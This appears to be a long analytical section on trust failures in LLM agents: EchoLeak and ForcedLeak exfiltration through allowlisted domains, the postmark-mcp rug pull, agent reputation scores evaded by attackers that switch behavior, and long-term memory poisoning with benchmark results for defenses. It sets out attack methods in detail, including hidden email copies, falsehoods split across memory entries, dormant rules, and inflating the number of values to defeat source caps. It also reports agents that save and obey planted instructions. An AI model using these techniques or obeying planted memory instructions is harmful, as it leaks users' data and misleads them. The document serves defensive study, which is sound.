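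In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date Aim Labs' report to January 2025, Microsoft's fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. Microsoft scored the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Since scores for the same flaw can differ by nearly two points, it would be unwise to read much into the small gap between EchoLeak's 9.3 and ForcedLeak's 9.4.

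Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. That description fits the prompt injection, but the allowlist entries failed for different reasons. EchoLeak's entry was for Teams, which Microsoft owned throughout, so a daily ownership check would have found nothing wrong. If the entry had expired, somebody would probably have renewed it, because it still pointed to a legitimate Microsoft product. The entry was too broad because it covered everything that any server under the domain name could do, including forwarding requests to third parties.

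Microsoft had the same problem again a year later. The image list that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing, and in 2026 the security company Varonis described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that used Bing's search-by-image function to do the forwarding. According to The Next Web, the victim only had to click one link on a genuine microsoft.com address, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft had evidently closed the Teams route without dealing with every other listed service that could fetch an outside address.

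### Controls for expiry and controls for scope

| Control | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck who holds each listed domain | Stops it, if the check comes before the attack | No effect, because Microsoft still owned Teams |
| List exact server names instead of wildcards | No effect, because the buyer can recreate any server name | Stops it only if the list leaves out the server that fetched outside content |
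| Allow only certain paths on a server | No effect, because the buyer controls every path | Stops it if the fetching service is on another path |
| Load only exact addresses already seen in public | Stops it | Stops it |
| Show no images in the agent's answers | Stops these image requests | Stops these image requests |

Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict content security policy that lists only the company's own addresses and uses no wildcards. They expect it to close the route through Teams, although they worked from public information and didn't test their proposals. But Teams runs on one of Microsoft's own addresses, so a policy that named the exact Teams server would follow their advice and still leave the route open, unless somebody had checked what that server could be made to fetch. Content security policies can also limit an entry to certain paths on a server, which fits this problem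 better, though someone then has to update the paths whenever the service changes.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest that Copilot should exclude external email from its answers unless the user asks for it. This would have stopped EchoLeak early in the attack. The rule wouldn't suit an agent that has to read enquiries from strangers, but Salesforce could forbid the agent to combine one lead's text with other customers' records.

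OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that doesn't depend on a site's reputation. OpenAI says lists of trusted sites fall short because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because the frequent warnings from a strict list lead to approval fatigue. ChatGPT therefore loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, it tries a different site or warns the user first.

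An image address containing a company's customer list is very unlikely to have appeared on the public web, so the check would have stopped both attacks without anyone needing to know who owned the domain or what the Teams service could do. As with a hash, any change to the address brings back the warning.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking data through the address itself. An attacker could in principle publish many harmless-looking addresses in advance and have the agent load the ones that spell out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that such leaks are "not a solved problem", but that the attacks have become more complex. The check also suits public web browsing better than a company's internal systems. A crawler can't see the private images in a CRM, so Salesforce would have to exempt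 its own image servers, which would create another allowlist.

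## Tools and agents that turn harmful after earning a good record

Salesforce's allowlist entry became dangerous after a domain changed hands, but a trust record can also fail while the same person controls the trusted tool. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. At first it only let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail-delivery service. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that found the change, thinks the address belonged to another of the developer's projects.

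If the online shop's agent had used this server, most of its checks would have missed the theft. The agent gives the tool a recipient, a subject and some text, and the server adds the hidden recipient afterwards. A monitor would see an ordinary call, and an employee asked to approve the email would see the right customer's address. The server then reports success and names only the intended recipient. Postmark's computers send the email, so it wouldn't pass through a filter on the shop's own mail system. The extra recipient should appear in the logs of sent mail, which Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) advises users to check.

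Koi says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions, during which developers recommended it to their teams and came to rely on it every day. That good record appears to have lasted about two days. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. A publisher can release a dozen versions in an afternoon, so the number of versions is weak evidence of how well anyone has tested a tool.

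The package's name was misleading from the start. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't yet published its own MCP server on npm. Its genuine server was on GitHub, and Koi says the package's developer copied the code from there. Anyone who installed the package because they thought it came from Postmark was relying on a poisoned record, while someone who had carefully tested version 1.0.10 and then accepted updates was relying on a stale one.

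### How much mail the package copied

Koi estimated that the package sent 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the outside address. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the estimate a guess and names no confirmed victims. It also sells a service that blocks such packages.

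The true figure may be much lower. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of the package, including those from before the malicious release. One organization can download a package many times, and npm also counts automated downloads by mirrors and scanners. Download counts don't measure how many people sent real email through the malicious version.

Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept working and copying mail. On 26 September OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Such a listing revokes trust only for users whose software checks the database.

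### Rug pulls

Security researchers call this kind of attack a rug pull, a term from cryptocurrency, where promoters attract investors and then disappear with the money. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) use the term in *ETDI* for attacks in which a tool's provider maliciously changes its functions, data access or permissions after the user has approved it. Unlike MCPoison, a rug pull doesn't require a change to the user's settings.

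The operator can change the tool's description or its code. A new description can carry a prompt injection into the model's context. New code can change what the tool does while the description the model reads stays the same. That code can arrive as a package update, as in Belt's example, or take effect on a remote server without the user receiving anything.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a tool that changes a computer's wallpaper every day. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider makes it search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The tool still reports its version as 1.0, so the user sees no new prompt. Similarly, the postmark-mcp code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18 still reported its version to agents as 1.0.0.

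### Signed and versioned tool definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). A tool's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. The provider writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, version, permissions, and input and output formats, then signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check who signed the definition and whether it has changed since.

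When an agent's software first encounters a tool, it checks the signature and asks the user for approval. It then stores the approved version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition. At later checks it compares the current definition with the stored record:

| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| The same version and the same hash | Continues without asking |
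| The same version but a different hash | Warns of possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Allows it, warns or blocks it, depending on local policy |

This would stop an operator from quietly rewriting a tool's description. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally lists the requests a service accepts and the replies it gives. If the provider changes the contract, the hash changes and the user is prompted again.

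None of these hashes covers the code the tool runs. Postmark-mcp took the same inputs and returned the same kind of reply before and after version 1.0.16, and a thief has no reason to declare a change in what the tool does. If the developer had signed a definition and left it unchanged, ETDI would have compared two identical hashes and let the agent continue. If the developer had given the definition a new version number with each release, users would have received more than a dozen prompts in three days, and the prompt for version 1.0.16 would have looked like all the others.

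ETDI would have done better against the developer's use of Postmark's name. The developer couldn't have signed as Postmark without Postmark's private key, so software that accepted only Postmark's key would have rejected the first version. But ETDI doesn't specify how users should get the right public key. Anyone can create a key pair, so a valid signature from an unknown developer proves only that the developer signed the definition.

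Bhatt and colleagues also suggest a policy engine, a separate program that judges each call by the tool, the action, the data involved and the circumstances. It could stop a wallpaper tool from reading documents, provided the tool can reach them only through the engine. They acknowledge this condition and want the software that enforces it audited or certified. In the postmark-mcp case, the engine would have received a request to email a customer, which was what the tool was for. Bhatt and colleagues leave automatic analysis of a tool's behavior to future work.

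For a server that runs on the user's own machine, a hash of the whole package would have detected the added line, but the user would still have had to read the new code or trust someone else's reading of it. Waiting would have been easier, because the package stayed on npm for about ten days and a company that refused any package less than two weeks old would never have installed it. A patient attacker can wait out such a rule, but has to keep a decoy working for longer.

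Neither measure helps with a remote server, because the user never receives its code. The shop could send test emails through the tool and look for unexpected recipients in Postmark's logs. But a careful thief would copy only messages that mention passwords or invoices, so the tests might not reveal the copying.

### Scoring agents by their past behavior

If nobody can inspect the inside of a tool or another company's agent, its past behavior is the obvious evidence to use. Some systems turn that evidence into a reputation score, a trust record they keep adjusting. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that several agents on one user's computer can share. The store scores each agent and stops it from writing or deleting memories if its score falls below 0.3. It also saves the writer's current score with each memory.

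Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, and each new signal about its behavior changes the score as follows:

new score = old score + *δ* / (1 + 0.01 × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of earlier signals, and *δ* is the size of the new one. A write that agrees with existing memories counts as +0.01, and a write that the system flags as suspicious counts as −0.03. The divisor grows with the agent's history, so each new signal counts for less. Bhardwaj included the divisor to keep scores stable, but it also protects an agent that turns bad after a long good record.

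A brand-new agent loses the full 0.03 for its first flagged write. An agent with 1,000 earlier signals loses only a eleventh of that, about 0.0027. To be blocked, either agent has to lose 0.7 points from a full score. Adding up the shrinking penalties gives a good approximation for the number of consecutive flagged writes this takes:

flagged writes before a block ≈ 0.263 × (100 + *n*)

The new agent is blocked at its 27th flagged write, and the agent with 1,000 earlier signals at about its 290th. An agent with 10,000 earlier signals would make more than 2,600 flagged writes before being blocked. The calculation assumes that the score can't rise above 1.0, a limit Bhardwaj doesn't specify. Without that limit, 1,000 good writes would raise the score to about 3.4, and the agent could make nearly 2,000 flagged writes before being blocked.

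These numbers include only the writes that the system flags. If it flags half of an agent's false entries, the agent can make twice as many. The agent can also offset flagged writes with consistent ones. Three consistent writes raise its score about as much as one flagged write lowers it, so an agent that keeps to this ratio could stay near a full score indefinitely.

One possible change would be to cap *n* at 100. Each flagged write would then lower an agent's score by at least 0.015, and an agent with a full score would be blocked after 47 of them, however long its history. A run of false alarms would also hurt an honest agent with a long history more than it does now. But with a false-alarm rate of 10%, an honest agent would still gain about three times as much from its good writes as it lost to false alarms.

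Bhardwaj used a different rule to test resistance to agents that turn bad. An agent's score started at 0.667 and was roughly the share of its weighted evidence that was good. One agent behaved normally for 100 operations, then added contradictory memories for the remaining 100 of a 200-operation run. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the blocking threshold. If each bad write carried the same weight, the score would have crossed the threshold only after about 77 of them. The test shows that the rule eventually catches such an agent, but only after the agent has had time to do considerable damage.

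### Checking each message as well as its sender

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system can expose agents that build trust before turning harmful if it checks every message as well as keeping a record of each sender. This check uses attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each part of its input. The team found that misleading messages produce different attention patterns from sound ones, and trained simple classifiers on those patterns to detect six problems, including factual errors, faulty logic and bias.

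In tests with groups of agents built on a small Llama model, the check caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and how the agents were connected. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack, and the groups made slightly more mistakes on their ordinary work. As a second penalty, based on the sender's record, the system removes an agent if the check flags more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 queries. This rule removed every malicious agent in the tests and no honest ones.

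The design applies the same message check to an agent with a good record as to a stranger, so an attacker gains little by behaving well for a month before sending a harmful message.

But He and colleagues only argue that their system would expose agents that behave well at first; they didn't test it against any. The removal rule looks weak against such agents. If an agent sent one message per query, the system would remove it only after flagging at least 17 of its latest 20 messages. An agent that misled the others in only half its messages would stay well below that limit. Protection would then depend almost entirely on the message check, which misses between one in ten and one in four malicious messages. The message check also wouldn't catch a tool like postmark-mcp, whose messages to the agent were normal while the theft took place elsewhere.

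### Frozen scores and scores that keep updating

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested attackers that switch behavior. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one attacker in each group arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the attacker talked honest agents out of initially correct answers, counting only questions the group got right without an attacker.

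In one defense, the system's owner gives the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers. Each agent's score is its accuracy squared, so an agent that gets eight right scores 0.64. Each message in the discussions carries its sender's score, and the agents have instructions to follow the most trusted speakers instead of the majority. The owner never changes the scores after the warm-up. In another version, the owner also checks the agents' first answers to a random 20% of the later questions and adjusts their scores.

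The switching attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then misleads the group. The table shows its success rate, along with results for an ordinary attacker that never pretends to be honest.

| Model | Ordinary attacker, no scores | Ordinary attacker, frozen scores | Switching attacker, frozen scores | Switching attacker, updated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
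| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen scores worked well against the ordinary attacker but greatly helped the one that switched. With GPT-OSS-120B, the switching attacker's success rate rose from 9% with no scores to 95% with frozen ones, probably because honest agents used the scores to decide whom to believe. An attacker with a perfect warm-up could outrank an honest agent that had made two mistakes, and its peers had instructions to defer to it.

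Continuing to update the scores lowered the attacker's success rate for every model, but for three of the five it stayed higher than with no scores at all. The comparison is fair because an attacker gains nothing by pretending to be honest during a warm-up when there are no scores to earn. On these three models, a group facing an attacker that turned harmful after the warm-up would have been better off without the reputation system.

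Abedini and colleagues helped the attacker by telling it exactly when the warm-up took place, but other aspects of the experiment favored the defense. The owner needs questions with known answers, which may not exist for the agents' real work. Because the owner scores only first answers, an attacker could presumably answer correctly at first and change its position during the discussion. Abedini and colleagues also note that an attacker might target only decisions that the test questions don't cover.

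Lowering an agent's score may also do little if the others have nobody else to listen to. Abedini and colleagues use a mathematical model of how opinions spread, and apply it to a group in which every agent communicates only with a central one. If the central agent is an attacker that never changes its mind, its share of the group's final opinion is

1/*N* + *ψ* × (*N* − 1)/*N*

where *N* is the number of agents and *ψ* is how far each honest agent yields to others instead of keeping its initial view. With six agents and *ψ* at 0.5, the attacker's share is 58%. The formula has no term for how much the others trust the attacker, because each of them has only one source. In the experiments without scores, attackers in the central position succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 33% in groups where everyone could talk to everyone. Many agent systems have a central coordinator of this kind.

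### Cheap new identities

A bad score deters an agent only if its operator can't easily start again under a new name. In SuperLocalMemory, a new agent starts with a full score and can make about 27 flagged writes before the system blocks it. Eleven new names used one after another would allow roughly as many flagged writes as a single agent with 1,000 earlier signals, without any honest work first. An attacker may find it hard to connect that many agents to SuperLocalMemory, because it runs on one person's computer, but doing so would be far easier in an open marketplace.

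Economists studied this problem long before AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed a game in which many players meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names for free. If players treat newcomers as well as established members, cheats can return under new names. Cooperation can survive if all newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation.

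For agents, paying dues would mean starting with a low score and few permissions. This makes new names less useful and so raises the value of established ones. An attacker could exploit the probation period, as Abedini's attackers exploited a similar warm-up, or try to buy or steal an established account. A system that starts newcomers low therefore also needs to limit what a good record can earn, for example by continuing to check messages from its most trusted agents.

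Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee, or giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. A fee would let the system trust newcomers sooner, but it would keep out some honest people who can't afford it. A tool registry could get a similar effect by accepting signing keys only from companies whose identity it had verified. That would have made it harder for the developer of postmark-mcp to return under another name, but it would also have made it harder for hobbyists to publish useful MCP servers for free.

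## False entries in an agent's long-term memory

A tool or agent has to behave well for a while to earn a good reputation score. Some companies have tried to skip this by telling people's AI assistants to remember them as trustworthy. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services.

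The companies hid the prompts behind share links and "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company, for instance as the go-to source on cryptocurrency in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it saves a poisoned record and may still favor that company months later, when the user has forgotten the click.

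Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many assistants saved the entry. Success varied between assistants and changed over time as companies added protections. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons to a website probably explains why so many businesses tried this.

A record like this can also cover more than the company intended. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there.

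### How a stranger's text becomes the agent's own note

A language model can only use the text in its context window, which empties when a session ends. Agents with long-term memory save notes outside the model and put some of them back into the context window in later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents write these notes:

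- The agent reads an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- The developer has told the agent to keep anything useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context window fills up or the session ends, so the agent summarizes the session and saves the summary.
- The agent finishes a task and writes down the steps as a procedure for next time.

An attacker without access to the memory store can exploit all four by putting text in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

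In a later session, the agent retrieves notes that resemble the current request and adds them to the context window. Resemblance shows that a note is relevant, but not that it is true. The note usually has no reliable record of its source, and the model processes it in the same stream of text as the user's request and the developer's instructions.

Suppose a stranger emails the online shop in March and mentions that the shop's courier now handles address changes through a certain website. The agent saves this as a useful fact. In April a customer asks to change a delivery address, and the agent sends them to the stranger's site. The shop's input detector could have stopped this only when the email arrived, because in April it scans just the customer's message, which is harmless.

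Researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning before companies tried it for marketing. AgentPoison (2024) planted entries activated by a chosen trigger, and MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary user's normal queries. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that text from outside sources could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about their users.

### How often planted text is saved and used

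Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, that measures whether an agent saves a planted falsehood and whether the falsehood affects a later session. Its 3,240 test cases cover tasks such as reading email, browsing and running code. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used later" is a share of the entries the agent saved.

| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used later |
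|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Tells the agent to save something once the user says "yes" or similar | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives summarizing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| States a falsehood as ordinary information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
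| Gets a harmful step into a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an end-to-end attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents use the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves to memory more freely and summarizes sooner. It also copies its stored memory into the developer's instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. These behaviors are meant to improve HERMES on long tasks, but they also make it easier to poison.

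Dash and colleagues then tested four existing prompt injection detectors on the planted texts. The best one, a large language model used as a guard, caught 84% of texts with an obvious sign of manipulation, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of texts without such a sign. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little. One detector then caught nearly equal shares of both kinds of text, but fewer than half of each.

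The stranger's email about the courier, for example, contains no command and doesn't try to change what the agent is doing. It is harmful only because it is false, and a detector that looks for instructions can't check where the courier really handles address changes.

The benchmark simplifies how some of the attacker's text reaches the agent. For email, Slack and web browsing, the agent received the text in a block labeled as untrusted outside data, and it still saved many of the falsehoods. Other models may save them at different rates. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that follows agents over many sessions, also found that one poisoned observation can affect later behavior, and that results differed widely between memory systems.

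### Falsehoods that arrive in pieces or wait for an occasion

If detectors miss false statements in incoming text, the agent could instead check each entry just before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ten models with 1,227 hand-checked cases. In the simplest cases, one entry contains the whole falsehood, such as a wrong address for the company's servers.

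In other cases the attacker splits the falsehood across several messages. One says that the company has two server environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. The agent is misled when it retrieves the pieces together. The remaining cases use dormant entries, such as a rule to send a copy of the month-end report to an outside address. The rule has no effect until somebody asks for that report.

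The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defense | One false entry | Split across entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check each entry for consistency before saving it | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Have a language model judge each entry before saving it | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Give more weight to reliable sources when retrieving | 44% | 17% | 72% |
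| Several defenses combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of otherwise successful attacks that used one entry, but only 56% of those that split the falsehood across several entries and 64% of those that used a dormant entry. Gao and colleagues explain that a check on single entries can't detect harm that arises only when the agent combines them or when a particular situation occurs later. Weighting sources at retrieval worked better against split falsehoods, probably because losing one piece often makes the attack fail.

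Some of this harm is visible earlier than Gao and colleagues suggest. The third message in the split example contains the attacker's address, and the dormant rule names an outside recipient. A consistency check may accept both because they contradict nothing in memory. A stricter check could test whether a stranger's message should be able to set a server address or a standing rule about email, which requires a record of where the entry came from.

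### Trust scores that fade with age

A different approach scores each memory, rather than whole agents as the reputation systems described earlier do. It saves doubtful entries but relies on them less. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records and has one memory shared by all staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make the agent remember that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, so that a colleague later gets the wrong record.

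Each candidate memory gets a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant and whether its answer matches the known correct one, which a real hospital wouldn't have. The system then lowers the score if it finds suspicious patterns, such as an instruction to use one patient's number instead of another's. It saves only entries with high enough scores. When the agent later searches its memory, the system reduces each score according to the entry's age and ignores entries below a threshold. It ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the question.

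Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ran 101 poisoned queries against this defense, once with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system evaluated 23 entries, scored them all at 0.4 or less, and rejected them. This kept out the poisoned entries but left the agent with no long-term memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system evaluated 151 entries and saved 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0, even though 54 of them were poisoned.

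Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, because a strict one blocks everything and a lenient one misses subtle attacks. But calibration couldn't have kept the poisoned entries out in the Gemini run. Every saved entry scored 1.0 and every rejected one 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values would have given the same result. Even a threshold of exactly 1.0 would have admitted all 54 poisoned entries, because the guard had wrongly scored each of them 1.0.

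Gao and colleagues retested this defense on their own cases and got better results. It cut successful attacks to 8% for single false entries, 30% for split ones and 37% for dormant ones. The defense is useful, but their simple consistency check worked better in all three groups.

Neither of the January runs shows whether fading helps. In one there was nothing in memory to fade, and in the other every entry still had its full score at the end. The arithmetic is easy to work out, however. Suppose scores halve every 30 days:

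current score = starting score × 2^(−days / 30)

An entry that starts at 0.9 falls below a threshold of 0.5 after about 25 days. The formula uses only the entry's age and starting score, so true and false entries fade alike. Fading therefore limits how long a false memory can do harm, but it also makes the agent forget true ones.

The starting score can make this worse. An entry that starts at 1.0, as Gemini's poisoned ones did, lasts 30 days, while a true entry that the guard scored at only 0.6 lasts about eight. A month-end rule that starts at 0.9 would fade before the end of the month if the attacker planted it on the 1st, but not if they planted it on the 10th. If the agent saves an entry again each time it uses it, the decay may also restart.

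In one part of the study, correct entries already in memory gave better protection than the scores did. The attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty. It succeeded about 7% of the time when the memory held six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient, because the agent mostly retrieved the correct entries instead of the false ones. Success rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three and the attacker sent more queries. The experiment used one pair of patients and one question. A new patient with no entries in memory would presumably get little protection.

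### Capping trust by source

The guard in the Gemini run based its score largely on what the attacker had written. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, argues that such a score can't be the basis of trust, because anyone who controls the text can also control the score. Singh built a memory called Nous that estimates a statement's reliability from its wording. It gave false statements phrased with authority an average reliability of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring system, so the result shows that confident wording can fool such a score, but it doesn't measure how often attackers fool real products.

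Singh's remedy is to give each source a trust level and use the lower of the two scores:

reliability = min(source score, wording score)

A hesitant statement from a good source still loses trust, but a confident statement from an unknown website can't be trusted more than the website itself. If the website's trust level is 0.2, a statement scored 0.96 counts as 0.2.

Nous stores each fact as a list of possible values, such as the databases a project might use, with a probability for each. A new report changes these probabilities according to how reliable it is. In a simulation, four trusted reports established the true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The attacker never succeeded against Nous, but the same 50 reports always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest value, one that went by majority, and one that trusted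 confident wording.

The arithmetic explains both the result and its limits. As Singh describes the rule, each report multiplies the odds of its own value, compared with any other value, by

*r* × (*n* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the report's reliability and *n* is the number of possible values. With two values and a reliability of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.25, so each repetition makes the claim less believable. At 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and repetition has no effect. At 0.6 it is 1.5, and an attacker who repeats the claim often enough will win. Singh accordingly found that the defense held up to a channel trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

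The formula also suggests a weakness that Singh's simulation wouldn't have revealed, because it used only one false value. If the attacker first invents five more values, *n* rises from two to seven, and the multiplier at a reliability of 0.2 becomes 1.5. The flood should then work even from a distrusted channel. A designer could prevent this by not letting such channels add new values, or by ignoring any report from them with a multiplier above 1.

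The cap also depends on correct information about sources. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, and the attack succeeded every time the false report came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text. To stop this, the system has to carry the original source's label through every tool and summary, a technique called taint tracking. With such labels in the simulation, the attack failed again, but Singh hasn't built a system that produces them.

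Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links are a hard case for the same reason. The company's words arrive in the box where the user normally types, so a simple label would give them the user's trust level. The hospital agent's attacker and honest staff also use the same channel, and a cap low enough to exclude the 54 poisoned entries would have excluded the 28 harmless ones too. Keeping each person's memories separate would protect colleagues, but they would lose the benefit of sharing.

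Capping trust by source also causes errors when a distrusted source is right. Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. At the shop, a customer's email may be the only record of a new delivery address. An agent that gives such emails little weight would keep sending parcels to the old address unless it had a way to confirm the change.

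### Confirming a memory before it can act

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) centers on confirmation. The main agent can't read untrusted memories directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns a handle, a reference that the main agent can pass along without seeing the content. Before the agent can read the content or use it in a sensitive action, a confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person, a language model or both decide whether to accept the value.

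Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the core proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. First, the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or confirmed it, character for character, for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same typed input, random choices, confirmation screens and decisions, the agent behaves identically in both, whatever the unread memories contain.

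The proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored entries can't change and that the screen shows what is really there. They also treat every confirmation as correct. A "trusted" value in this system is one the user supplied or authorized, and it may still be false. If the shop's employee confirms the stranger's website as the courier's, the proof still holds, but the customer goes to the wrong site.

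A confirmation also creates a new, fairly broad trust record. It covers one exact value and one tool, but it isn't limited to a particular task, purpose or time. An employee who confirms an outside accountant's address so that the agent can email an invoice has also authorized that address for later emails, including one with the customer list attached. The confirmation still applies if the accountant leaves and somebody else takes over the mailbox.

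In tests, Jiang and colleagues planted instructions in an email assistant's memory that told it to send private data to an attacker. Some undefended assistants did so in 80% of cases. When language models decided on the confirmations, no attacks on PerMIT succeeded. But a version that accepted every confirmation let through just 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on the main model, so the experiment is stronger evidence for separating memory from the agent than for the judgment of the confirming models. Those models also rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests. In the worst combination, an overall score for useful memory abilities fell from 90 to 50.

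The same test included an older defense that was supposed to block outgoing email after the agent had read untrusted text. In some configurations, it failed in 10% of cases. Jiang and colleagues traced this to the email search tool, which marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that controlled sending. PerMIT's rule, even if sound, could fail in the same way if one tool doesn't apply it.

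PerMIT also lets users share confirmations. Once ten users have endorsed an entry for a tool, others can use it for that tool without being asked to confirm it. A panel of later users settles disputes. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry would be approved for shared use in at most 0.9% of attempts if the attacker controls two accounts and each honest reviewer catches the poison 60% of the time. Without a dispute, all eight honest endorsers would have to miss it, a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%.

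That figure depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If each caught the poison 13.6% of the time, the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers, all eight would miss it 31% of the time, even if their errors were independent. Language models may be more attentive, but correlated errors raised the risk in Jiang and colleagues' simulations.

### What the defenses cost when nobody is attacking

Most text that an agent remembers is harmless, so a defense's side effects could matter even if they are small for each entry. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four memory defenses on ordinary conversations with no attacks. The agent read 150 turns from each of five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik repeated every condition three times.

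None of the defenses measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a point or two. Individually, the defenses added between 0% and 3% more tokens (the units of text that models process), and all four together added 4.5%. Gao and colleagues likewise found that their consistency check lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one point.

Bhowmik had earlier reported that one defense, a filter on retrieved memories, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But that experiment had used different models for the defended and undefended agents. A new comparison showed that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could easily have been due to chance.

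The defenses reduced performance only slightly, partly because they seldom acted. The search for known attack phrases never found one, and the source check couldn't reject anything because it treated every turn as coming from the user. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Singh's finding that capping trust by source can substantially reduce performance when outsiders supply true information. Bhowmik also cites an earlier test in which false alarms from a prompt-injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

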